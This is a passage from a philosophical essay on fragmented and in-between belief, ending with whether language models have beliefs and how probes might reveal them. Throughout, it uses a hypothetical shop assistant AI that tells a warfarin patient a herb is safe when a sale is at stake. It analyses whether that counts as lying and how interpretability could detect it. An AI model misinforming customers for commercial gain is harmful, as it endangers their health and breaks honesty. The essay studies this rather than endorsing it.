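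The structures are organised first by where a person learned something. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café, it goes into the structure for that café, and you will recall it faster when something reminds you of the place. If your surroundings don't lead you to the right structure, the mind tries other headings, such as the subject you are thinking about, and then recently opened structures.

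This account predicts that people remember things better in the place where they learned them. The most famous evidence is a 1975 study by Godden and Baddeley, in which 16 divers heard lists of words on land or underwater and tried to recall them four minutes later in one setting or the other. They recalled far more when the settings matched. Cohen's d measures the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers normally call 0.8 large, and the divers' results imply at least 2.7.

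Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated the study with 16 divers and found no benefit from recalling words in the setting where they were learned. Divers who had learned words underwater recalled more of them on land. However, Murre used a heated indoor pool less than two metres deep instead of cold open water, and tested each diver in about an hour and a half instead of over four days. Murre later corrected the statistical analysis in an *Addendum* (2022) and reached the same conclusion. Bibik, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley*, also failed to reproduce the original result with virtual settings.

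Murre still considers the general effect well established, but it is often weak, with an effect size (d) of around 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that a person tested where she learned the words will outscore someone tested elsewhere about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the place made no difference. A change of surroundings therefore impairs recall slightly, much less than we would expect if it cut off access to one memory store and gave access to another.

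Other findings fit compartments better. A dog that has learned in one room to expect food when a bell rings will stop salivating at the bell if an experimenter repeatedly rings it without food in a second room. Back in the first room, the dog salivates again. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, the same effect occurs in people, and the original response can survive as many as 160 trials of unlearning. They explain this by supposing that the unlearning in the second room doesn't change the fragment that the first room activates. However, these are conditioned responses, which may not be beliefs.

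They also cite a study of how people store lists. Participants memorised 20 everyday objects from a blue basket and later learned a second set laid out on a table. The researchers reminded one group of the first session and taught them the second list in the same room. When this group later recalled the first list, they mistakenly included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first list when recalling the second. Participants who learned the second list in a different room without a reminder made fewer mistakes, and made them equally in both directions. Perhaps the reminder reopened the stored first list, and the new objects were added to it.

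Research on expertise comes closer to showing that cues can switch people between contradictory bodies of knowledge. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict the spread of bush fires. The experts were usually accurate but made some large errors, and the researchers concluded that experts' use of their knowledge depends on context. *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* reports that people sometimes master a complex task by building separate "parcels" of partial knowledge. Two parcels can contradict each other, and people may use one while ignoring what they demonstrably know in another. The paper describes four categorization experiments, including tasks in which a cue marked the boundary between parts of the problem. Such tasks give people a reason to keep two sets of rules apart, but people may have no such reason with everyday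 beliefs about whales or warfarin.

### Norby's objection

The philosopher Aaron Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that fragments are real or that they explain anything. Psychologists divide memory into systems, such as one for knowledge about animals and another for knowledge about tools. But a picture of an octopus can bring to mind facts about octopuses without bringing to mind facts about spiders, although both belong to the animal system. A person could therefore believe that octopuses have eight legs and are not arachnids, but also that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid, without noticing the conflict. A fragmentation theorist would have to assign these beliefs to separate fragments even though they belong to the same memory system.

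Norby thinks the theory of fragmented belief is trivial if fragments are only a useful way of describing what people do. Under the theory, if you believe something, you will act as though it were true whenever the fragment that contains the belief is active. But "active" just means that the fragment guides what you do, so the theory implies only that you will act on the belief whenever you are disposed to act on it. Adding the conditions under which particular beliefs become active would make the theory informative, but psychologists can state those conditions without mentioning fragments.

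A weaker version, which requires only that a believer act on her belief in some circumstances, counts too many people as believers. Norby adapts an example from Stalnaker in which someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold. You talk as though it were to keep the conversation moving, but you never believe it. In the supplement case, an assistant could similarly go along with a customer's assumption that a herb is harmless without believing it.

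To answer the charge of triviality, a defender of fragments has to make a prediction that would not follow if each belief simply had its own cues. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account makes two such predictions. Beliefs that a person acquired together should become available or unavailable as a group, and correcting one belief should affect the rest of its group but not copies of that belief in other groups. The mistakes with the two lists are some evidence of grouping, but the weak effect of surroundings on recall counts against groups that depend on place.

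The gold tooth case is easier to deal with. If someone asked you during the conversation whether the tooth was gold, you would immediately say no. Your knowledge was available the whole time, so an access table would include it on the row for that conversation. Lewis would have said "east–west" if asked directly which way Nassau Street ran.

Norby's doubt about whether fragments are psychologically real is harder to answer. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two separate stores and one store that a person can search only half of at a time. They say they have no idea how to tell whether a failure comes from poor organisation or poor search. So although they describe fragments as structures in memory, their evidence concerns only patterns of access, and a processing theorist could accept much of it. They admit that they have not established fragmentation, and suspect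 that memory is somewhere between fully fragmented and fully connected.

Sommer and Lombrozo have a similar doubt. If fragments correspond to topics, all three whale questions should fall within the same fragment, where the contradiction would not have lasted. If every statement has its own fragment, fragments explain nothing. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that, in their theory, fragments depend first on where a person learned something, and that a participant may have learned about mammals at school and about whales at an aquarium. But nobody recorded where the participants learned these things, so this reply could explain any result.

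The evidence that people give inconsistent answers is strong, and the misinformation studies are good evidence that memory can contain inconsistent information. The evidence that memory is divided into separate parts, and that cues switch between them, is much more uneven. It is strongest for conditioned responses and for tasks that have boundaries of their own, and weak for ordinary factual beliefs.

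### Contradictions from honest people

We can doubt that a contradiction reveals a lie without settling how memory works. The participants in the whale experiments had no apparent reason to deceive anyone. They earned 75 cents or a dollar for a few minutes' work, and many of those who contradicted themselves admitted the mistake when they saw their answers side by side. The people who blamed burning paint for the fumes had nothing to gain by it either.

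A contradiction is weaker evidence of lying when honest people often contradict themselves on questions of that kind. Imagine 100 speakers, five of whom are liars who always contradict themselves. If 20% of the honest speakers also do so, as in the opaque order of the first whale experiment, 19 honest people and five liars will contradict themselves, so only about one in five of that group is lying. If the honest rate is 2%, the group will contain about two honest people and five liars, so most of its members are lying.

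Sommer and Lombrozo chose questions that would catch people out, so the rate in ordinary conversation may be well below 20%. None of these experiments measured how often an honest person consistently answers a plain question one way in one setting and the opposite way in another, as the shop's assistant does. The firefighter study comes closest. Its participants answered differently about particular cases than they did about general questions, and they showed no sign of a motive to mislead.

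## In-between belief

Someone who gives contradictory answers may not have a definite body of information behind each one, although a fragmentation theorist would look for one. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. People can have some of these dispositions without the others, so they can be in between believing and not believing.

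### Fitting a stereotype

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people associate with something. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Schwitzgebel combines the two ideas in the dispositional stereotype, a stereotype made up of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at minor provocations and taking a long time to cool off after a fight, and a person is hot-tempered if she fits it well enough.

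He thinks that beliefs work in the same way. In his main example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. The stereotype for this belief contains dispositions of three kinds:

- behaviour, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest;
- reasoning, such as concluding that there is beer in the house;
- experience, such as feeling surprised if he opens the fridge and finds none.

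No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for believing that there is beer in the fridge. Even sincere agreement with a sentence isn't enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't really understand. Someone with every disposition in the stereotype has the belief, and someone with none of them doesn't. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief.

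Two people can also fit a stereotype about equally well but in different respects. A pharmacist might answer every exam question about St John's wort and warfarin correctly but never think of the interaction at the counter. Her colleague might steer patients on warfarin away from the herb out of habit but get those questions wrong. Each has some of the dispositions expected of someone who believes that the herb weakens the drug. A single score for how well each pharmacist fits the stereotype would hide this difference, which matters to their patients.

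Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, compares beliefs with personality traits. Extraverts stereotypically enjoy parties, talk a lot and take the lead in social situations, but few people do all of this all the time. If a woman is loud among friends and silent among strangers, we can say when she is outgoing and when she isn't. Few of us would suppose that a further fact hidden inside her settles whether she is really an extravert. Similarly, on his account, once we have described all of a person's dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what she believes. When her dispositions only partly match the stereotype for a belief, Schwitzgebel's answer to "Does she believe it?" is "kind of".

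A plain yes or no can still be useful for a particular purpose. In one of his earlier examples, a child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict her score in a quiz about dates, we can say she believes they landed in 1620. If we want to know how well she understands the history, we would hesitate to say so. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the most useful description of it changes. In the supplement case, by contrast, the assistant's own answers change with the setting.

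### Forgetting, context and conduct

Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the phone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. Soon after he moved out, he could recite it easily. Later it took some effort, and by the time he wrote the paper he needed a prompt. He expected that one day he would only be able to pick it out of a list, and eventually he would forget it altogether. It is hard to name the day he stopped believing this was the number. His confidence didn't fall smoothly either, because he could be certain of the number with one prompt and have no idea with another.

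In other cases, what people say depends on what comes to mind. Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a male anarchist. If she thought of this word, she would reject the rule, but she usually doesn't.

Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son uses them. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. Saying that her belief changes with the situation doesn't tell us what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son. Schwitzgebel thinks that we could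 know everything about Geraldine and still be unable to class her as believing or not believing that he smokes.

A person's considered judgment can also conflict with much of what she does. In Schwitzgebel's best-known case, Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, her black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white or Asian student had made it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it. She isn't lying when she defends equality, and she doesn't feel unsure about it.

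Several philosophers who have discussed similar cases would give a firmer verdict. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she judges to be true on reflection. Gendler would attribute her other reactions to "alief", a term for automatic and habitual responses that don't adjust to evidence as beliefs do. David Hunter would say that Juliet believes what guides her everyday conduct, even though she considers it false.

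Schwitzgebel objects that each view leaves out something we want to know when we ask what a person believes. He also thinks that Gendler draws the line between belief and habit too sharply. For example, after he starts parking in a new lot, he sets off from his office in a new direction, sometimes without conscious thought. But considered judgments can resist evidence when they are tied to someone's politics.

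Schwitzgebel prefers a broad account partly for practical reasons. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), he argues that people who endorse the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid don't fully believe it unless they also live accordingly, and that using the word "belief" in this way directs attention to what matters most. This is a recommendation about how to use a word, and it suits some purposes better than others. Juliet's whole pattern of conduct is the better guide to whether she will treat her students fairly, but what she sincerely endorsed at the time matters more for judging whether she lied in a debate.

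### Departures with an excuse

Nobody shows every disposition in a stereotype all the time, so we need a way to decide which lapses count against a belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer his guest a beer, and may even deny that he has any, but he still believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel explains this by saying that the dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. Joe will agree that there is beer in the fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is able to answer and has not decided to lie. When one of these conditions fails, he has an excuse, and his failure to agree doesn't count against the belief.

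A liar therefore still fully believes what he denies. He departs from the stereotype because he has a motive to hide his belief, but he still fits it in the ways the lie doesn't affect. While Joe tells his guest that the fridge is empty, he may be thinking about the beer and hoping that the guest doesn't look, and he can get one when the guest leaves. If Joe denied having beer when he wasn't lying, misunderstanding the question or under outside pressure, we would conclude that he didn't realise it was there. We would also expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways, perhaps by going out to buy more.

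An in-between believer departs from the stereotype without an excuse of this kind. Juliet isn't trying to hide her belief in equality when a black student's insight surprises her, and she has many similar reactions. We can't tell from the contradiction alone whether a speaker is lying or in between, because both say one thing and elsewhere say or do something that conflicts with it. To tell them apart, we have to find out why the speaker departed from the stereotype.

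A motive for making a false statement doesn't always excuse it, as Geraldine's case shows. She has a strong motive for denying that her son smokes marijuana, since she finds the thought painful. But over lunch she isn't hiding something she privately accepts from her friend. The motive has affected what she thinks as well as what she says. A motive excuses a false statement only if it is a motive for concealment and the speaker still thinks and acts like a believer wherever concealment doesn't require otherwise.

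This complicates the test of removing the sale in the supplement case. Suppose the assistant calls the herb safe only when a sale is at stake. The sale evidently affects its answers, but it could do so by biasing the assistant's judgment or by giving it a reason to hide the danger. An investigator would have to look at what else the assistant does in those chats. If it makes private notes about the danger, or steers the customer away from questions that would reveal it, it is like Joe. If it also calls the combination harmless in its private notes, it is more like Geraldine at lunch. A single note wouldn't settle the question, just as the order form didn't.

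Schwitzgebel accepts that excuses must have limits. Otherwise, we could defend any claim about what a person believes by excusing everything she does to the contrary. His rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the general description of her useless. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that it will hold him, because his reaction is narrow and doesn't extend to his conclusions about the floor. Juliet's reactions are broad and include judgments about whose work is good and whom to hire.

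He doesn't think anyone can turn this into a precise rule. In the 2002 paper he considers saying that an excuse covers only departures confined to particular circumstances, but decides that this adds nothing, because we already make an exception to a generalisation only when the exception leaves it broadly accurate. Some conditions, such as distraction or a failure to reason correctly, excuse a person only partly. The account separates a calculating liar from someone like Juliet clearly enough, but investigators could agree on everything an assistant did under commercial pressure and still disagree about whether the pressure excused it.

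### Steady doubt and changing certainty

Degrees of belief might describe these people without in-between belief, most simply by giving each of them a middling degree of belief. Schwitzgebel rejects this for Ellen and Geraldine because neither is about 60% sure of anything. Each is quite confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, unlike someone who doesn't know who will win an election.

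The difference affects how people bet and what they tell others. Suppose Ann's degree of belief that St John's wort weakens warfarin is always 0.5. Beth's is 0.95 in a quiz and 0.05 in a shop, so if she spends equal time in each, her average is also 0.5. Each can buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the herb weakens the drug. Ann values the ticket at 50 cents wherever she is. Beth will buy it for 90 cents during the quiz and sell it for 10 cents in the shop, so she loses 80 cents whether or not the herb weakens the drug. When a customer asks about the interaction, Ann has reason to hedge or look up the answer, while Beth confidently says there is none.

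Schwitzgebel quotes a better proposal from the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom, who suggests that an in-between believer is someone whose degree of belief at a given time is highly sensitive to context. This describes Beth exactly. It also seems to fit Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his route to work will be closed, but drives towards the bridge the next day anyway. His degree of belief that it is closed would be high while he read the email and low while he was driving.

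Schwitzgebel replies that this doesn't describe a person's overall attitude. When Juliet is mowing the lawn, thinking about neither students nor arguments about equality, we can still ask what she believes about race and intelligence, because people don't lose their beliefs when they think about something else. But Rowbottom could follow Elga and Rayo in looking at all her situations together. Juliet's overall attitude would then be the full set of numbers, including those for situations she isn't in.

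Juliet's two tendencies can also operate at the same time. She might undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Schwitzgebel points out that a single degree of belief at any one time can't represent this. A defender of degrees of belief would have to assign different numbers to different tasks, one for Juliet's grading and another for her opinion of the essay's thesis. Stalnaker's chess player, who plays well while giving bad advice, would likewise need one number for playing and another for advising.

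With these changes, degrees of belief can describe Juliet in more detail than the phrase "in-between" does, so Rowbottom's proposal is much more plausible than a steady 0.5. But the result looks a lot like an access table, and it still doesn't settle whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. Schwitzgebel could accept every number in the table and still say that she "kind of" believes it.

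### Stored representations

Representationalists think of a belief as something the mind stores. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. A representation of this fact may then enter Kai's memory, where Kai can recall it when needed. Schwitzgebel's cases seem awkward for this view because a representation is either in memory or not, which would mean that nobody can "kind of" believe something.

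Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that the cases seem unclear because the descriptions leave out relevant details. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name may have lost it from memory, or may still have it but need help to retrieve it. Psychologists can investigate which is true by testing recall and recognition under different conditions. On their view, the implicit racist has both racist and egalitarian beliefs, stored in separate fragments. She uses the egalitarian beliefs for conscious planning and speech, while the racist ones affect low-level behaviour such as crossing the street to avoid someone.

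Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that stored beliefs explain behaviour that a list of dispositions only describes. According to dissonance theory in social psychology, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest. They suggest that talk of teenagers and marijuana activates two conflicting beliefs in Geraldine, and that she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Schwitzgebel includes the harsh judgment in his description of her but doesn't explain it.

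Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give another example, in which people sort a pack of cards. People are much faster and make fewer mistakes when they have to pick out the spades and clubs than when they have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the difference comes from how people represent the task. A theorist who says only that people given the second instruction are disposed to sort slowly restates the result without explaining it.

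Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, responds that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind works. They have to say which representations cause a given action, and which of a huge number of nearly equivalent ones a person has stored. They also have to explain gradual changes of belief. He had earlier illustrated the problem of equivalent representations with the number of planets. Someone who believes there are eight presumably also believes there are fewer than nine, but it is less clear whether he believes there are fewer than 127, or how many such beliefs he has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could show which beliefs are stored. It takes longer to work something out than to recall it, so people should be slower to agree to claims they haven't stored.

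Part of this dispute depends on what scientists find. In the blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon his account if we could identify the mental structure a person has when she believes, for instance, that her daughter is at school. He thinks cognitive science is too unsettled for us to rely on any such structure yet.

Another part concerns what we want to call a belief. Schwitzgebel imagines that a 22nd-century brain scanner finds a sentence stored in Andi's mind that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". Andi never says this. When asked, she guesses that newborn giraffes are at most three feet tall, and she would be surprised to hear otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks she plainly doesn't believe the stored sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can agree, because on their theory a representation counts as a belief only if the mind acquires,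 stores and changes it in the ways typical of beliefs. Andi's case suggests that finding the warfarin interaction somewhere inside the assistant would not be enough to show that the assistant believed in it.

The objection from explanation is strong, but it applies mainly to treating dispositions as a complete account of belief. In 2002, Schwitzgebel offered his account as a supplement to theories of stored representations. Even if such a theory correctly explains why Juliet's reactions conflict, we may still have no good yes-or-no answer about what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect ordinary yes-or-no descriptions to fail in many cases, and they conclude that we should abandon those descriptions and study what the mind has stored.

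### Beliefs without a stereotype

Moore and Botterill (2023), who are also representationalists, think Schwitzgebel has grouped together cases with different explanations (*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*). Someone who struggles to remember a friend's name has trouble accessing a belief. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has contradictory beliefs. Juliet and Ben probably have conscious beliefs that conflict with processes outside consciousness. Moore and Botterill compare these processes to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can walk around obstacles they say they can't see.

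Their main objection is that most beliefs have no dispositional stereotype. Greed and a short temper show themselves in definite ways, but what someone does because of a belief depends on her other beliefs and on what she wants. Socrates drank hemlock although he was certain it would kill him. A person who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. The belief that there is beer in the fridge is a convenient example only because so many people would react to it in the same way, but someone who disapproved of alcohol might throw the beer out.

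The difficulty is greatest for beliefs that have little to do with daily life, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena. Moore and Botterill think we could say at most that people who believe this will affirm it if they want to be informative. They call this a "quiz-game version" of the theory.

Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper contains part of a reply. He allows the dispositions in a stereotype to depend on what a person wants, because he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other states of mind. He accepts that a man who believes his aunt is about to arrive at the station will go there only if he wants to pick her up. A stereotype also includes dispositions to draw conclusions and have feelings. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will infer that he died on an island, and may be surprised to read that he died in Paris.

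Moore and Botterill argue that making dispositions relative to desires won't work, because the list of possible reactions to a belief would become hopelessly complicated. They compare it to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by each form of transport. This is a good reason to doubt that beliefs are only dispositions. It is a weaker objection to in-between belief, since Moore and Botterill accept that there is sometimes no clear answer to what a person really believes.

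Their objection still matters for the supplement case, because a speaker can't partly fit a stereotype that includes almost no dispositions. A pharmacist who believes in the interaction will warn patients, question prescriptions and keep the herb away from a relative on warfarin, and another pharmacist might have only some of these dispositions. If an assistant only answers questions, its contradictory answers are most of the available evidence, and calling it in between adds little to saying that it contradicted itself. The description is more informative if the assistant also plans treatments, writes notes and places orders. Feelings such as surprise are a separate problem, which one can set aside by asking only about belief*, the pattern of behaviour and reasoning without any claim about consciousness.

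### Two definite states or no verdict

In a case like Lewis's muddle about Princeton, a fragmentation theorist identifies two definite states and says when each is active. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can fully believe both a claim and its denial, because the two beliefs involve conflicting dispositions. He is also wary of saying that part of Juliet believes one thing and part of her believes the opposite. Anyone who means this literally has to explain how the parts communicate and how many of their attitudes they share. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that it is worthwhile to say she has both beliefs, because this conveys something true about how her mind is organised.

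The two accounts describe Lewis differently even when he is at home and not thinking about directions. On Stalnaker's view, he still has both maps of the town, whereas Schwitzgebel would more naturally say that he is between believing and not believing that Nassau Street runs east–west. The accounts may agree about some shorter periods, since Schwitzgebel allows that Ben may fully believe that the bridge is closed just after he reads the email, when all his dispositions may briefly fit that belief.

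The version of fragmentation determines whether this is more than a difference in wording. Elga and Rayo take their test for belief from Schwitzgebel, so they can fill in every row of Juliet's access table and still agree with his verdict that she is in between.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory conflicts more seriously with Schwitzgebel's account because it makes claims about memory. It predicts which beliefs become available together and which ones a correction affects, while Schwitzgebel's account makes no such predictions. Evidence for these predictions would show that fragmentation explains something that in-between belief does not.

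The accounts also differ over whether inconsistent behavior has to follow a pattern. A fragmentation theorist expects a person to act on one consistent picture while a fragment is active, whereas Schwitzgebel's account allows any mix of dispositions. Suppose that the shop's assistant tells the customer that the herb is safe with warfarin, sees no reason for her to tell her doctor and is willing to set up a monthly order. All of this fits a single fragment that represents the combination as harmless. Suppose instead that it calls the combination safe but, in the same chat, advises her to have an extra blood test in case her warfarin stops working. A fragmentation theorist could assign the advice to a second active fragment, but if almost every sentence needs its own fragment, "in-between" is the more accurate description.

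The choice between the two models affects what we must settle before inferring that the assistant knew its sales answer was false. If the assistant is fragmented, it may have a definite state that represents the answer as false, and we can ask whether that state counts as knowledge while another fragment is active. If it is in between, it had no settled belief that the answer was false. Most philosophers think knowledge requires settled belief, and if they are right, the assistant did not know. Schwitzgebel disagrees and holds that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed.

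## Criteria for belief in a language model

Only something that can have beliefs can have divided or partial ones. A library may own two books that disagree about whether St John's wort is safe with warfarin, but nobody would call the library a liar or a fragmented believer. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about dictionaries and animal tracks in the snow. We can learn about the world from both, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

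If the supplement shop's assistant is like a dictionary, it had no belief that its sales answer could contradict. Philosophers disagree about what more a language model would need to have beliefs. Some look to its behaviour, and others to its internal states or the purpose of its training.

### Belief without consciousness

On Schwitzgebel's account, the stereotype for a belief includes conscious experiences. He expects a long dispute about whether AI systems have any experiences. To let us talk about what they "think" in the meantime, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defines belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a proposition P if it meets five conditions:

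1. It consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks about P directly.
2. It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for instance because P supports the answer to another question.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P is true, or denies anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply a further proposition that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs that proposition or enters a state that makes it easier to output later.
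5. These dispositions are relatively stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then explained that manganese has atomic number 25, so the answer must be number 27, "which is iron". Finally, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it got the question right or wrong without contradicting itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5 was equally inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs.

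Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time did not generally meet the conditions. They made things up, lost track of earlier commitments and drew inconsistent inferences. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because the models gave very stable answers about it and used it well in inferences. It is already natural to say that ChatGPT "knows" this about Paris, and he thinks that is probably enough for belief*.

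Newer models have replaced both of the models he tried. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), thinking of early language models as having beliefs was not necessarily useful, but highly capable models are coherent enough that describing them this way predicts their behaviour well.

However, the exception for common knowledge may be less secure than it seemed. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to give up basic facts, such as that the Earth is round, without offering evidence against them. Every model they tested in October 2025 and February 2026 gave way in at least one conversation, either by endorsing a falsehood or by suspending judgment, although some newer models held out longer. This counts against their meeting the fifth condition, but that condition requires only relative stability, and Sokol and colleagues recorded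 whether a model ever gave way rather than how often. They also didn't try the same conversations on people.

Schwitzgebel doesn't expect a sharp line between a model's beliefs* and its unstable answers. The description only has to work for the purpose at hand. He imagines a robot that helps nurses and has left some pills in a drawer. If the robot goes to that drawer when a patient needs the pills, tells others that they are there, and, if the drawer is empty, asks whether somebody has moved them, it clearly believes* that they were in the drawer.

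But if this robot has no conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel would call it at best an in-between believer. It fits the behavioural part of the stereotype but has none of the feelings or conscious thoughts that we also care about when we ask what someone believes. The same would be true of a language model without consciousness, no matter how consistent its answers were.

This way of being in between doesn't explain contradictions, because a model without consciousness would be in between about Paris as much as about warfarin, even if it never wavered on either. To compare the assistant with Juliet, the professor whose reactions conflict with her belief in racial equality, we have to ask whether the assistant only partly meets the conditions for belief*.

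### Looking for truth inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can find stable beliefs in a model by studying only its behaviour. We can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one to bet a dollar on. This test is hard to apply to a model, because it can't spend a dollar and we don't know that it would want one. But researchers can inspect and change every number in a model's computations, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation that classifies sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text.

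Researchers often search for such a representation with a probe, a separate program trained to predict whether a sentence is true from the model's activations alone. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the activations for true and false sentences consistently differ along one line, researchers call that line a truth direction.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

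- Accuracy: the representation is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence, and extends to combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way a believer would, to determine what to write.

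A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts that contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added some, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original set. Coherence isn't enough either, because a model's record of what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as its record of what is true.

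The requirement that a model use a representation is especially important for detecting lies. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. A model can therefore use a representation without asserting its content. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations so that the model represents a true sentence as false, then checking whether its answers get worse.

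### One truth direction or several

If a model met the uniformity criterion, it would record truth in the same way for every subject, and so could have something like the single body of information that the unified model of belief requires. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might instead track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. This is roughly what we would expect if its information were fragmented into separate stores.

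But a model can represent truth uniformly and still be fragmented, because uniformity concerns how it records truth, while fragmentation concerns what information guides it under different conditions. For example, an assistant could mark the warfarin interaction as true in a quiz and false in a sales chat, along the same truth direction both times.

An investigator needs uniformity to detect this. Suppose she trains a probe on quiz questions and applies it to the sales chat. If the probe reads "false", the assistant may have marked the interaction as false, or it may record truth differently when it is selling, in which case she can't conclude anything from the reading.

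The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on large models. They found strong accuracy and moderate coherence. Changing the activations along the truth direction reliably changed what the models did. When they trained probes on varied data, the directions were consistent across subject areas. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions work in every domain tested, while others work in one domain but do little better than chance elsewhere.

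Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions also depend on the type of task, and that they change significantly when a model is just told to judge whether statements are correct. This is a serious problem for the investigator, because the assistant gets different instructions in a quiz than in a sales chat. Before relying on her probe in the sales chat, she should test it there on facts that the assistant has no reason to hide, such as the price of a bottle.

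Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that reading beliefs directly from a model's internal states is too fragile a method, and want to base claims about its beliefs on its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Using both kinds of evidence makes sense for the shop's assistant, since a probe reading means little until we know how it relates to what the assistant does.

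### Models that aim at the truth

Hofweber and colleagues would also ask what a model's internal states are for. A person who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but she does make one by believing it. A false belief is defective even if it is useful.

Developers first pre-train a language model, which means training it to predict how text continues. After pre-training, the model's internal states fulfill their function if they help it predict text. A false picture of the world might serve this purpose better than a true one if it is simpler and predicts what people write equally well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world.

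Developers usually then fine-tune the model, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire truth as one of their aims and may become beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting the model to the world through a camera, could have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues say they haven't worked out exactly what is required. One difficulty is that raters can only reward what they think is true.

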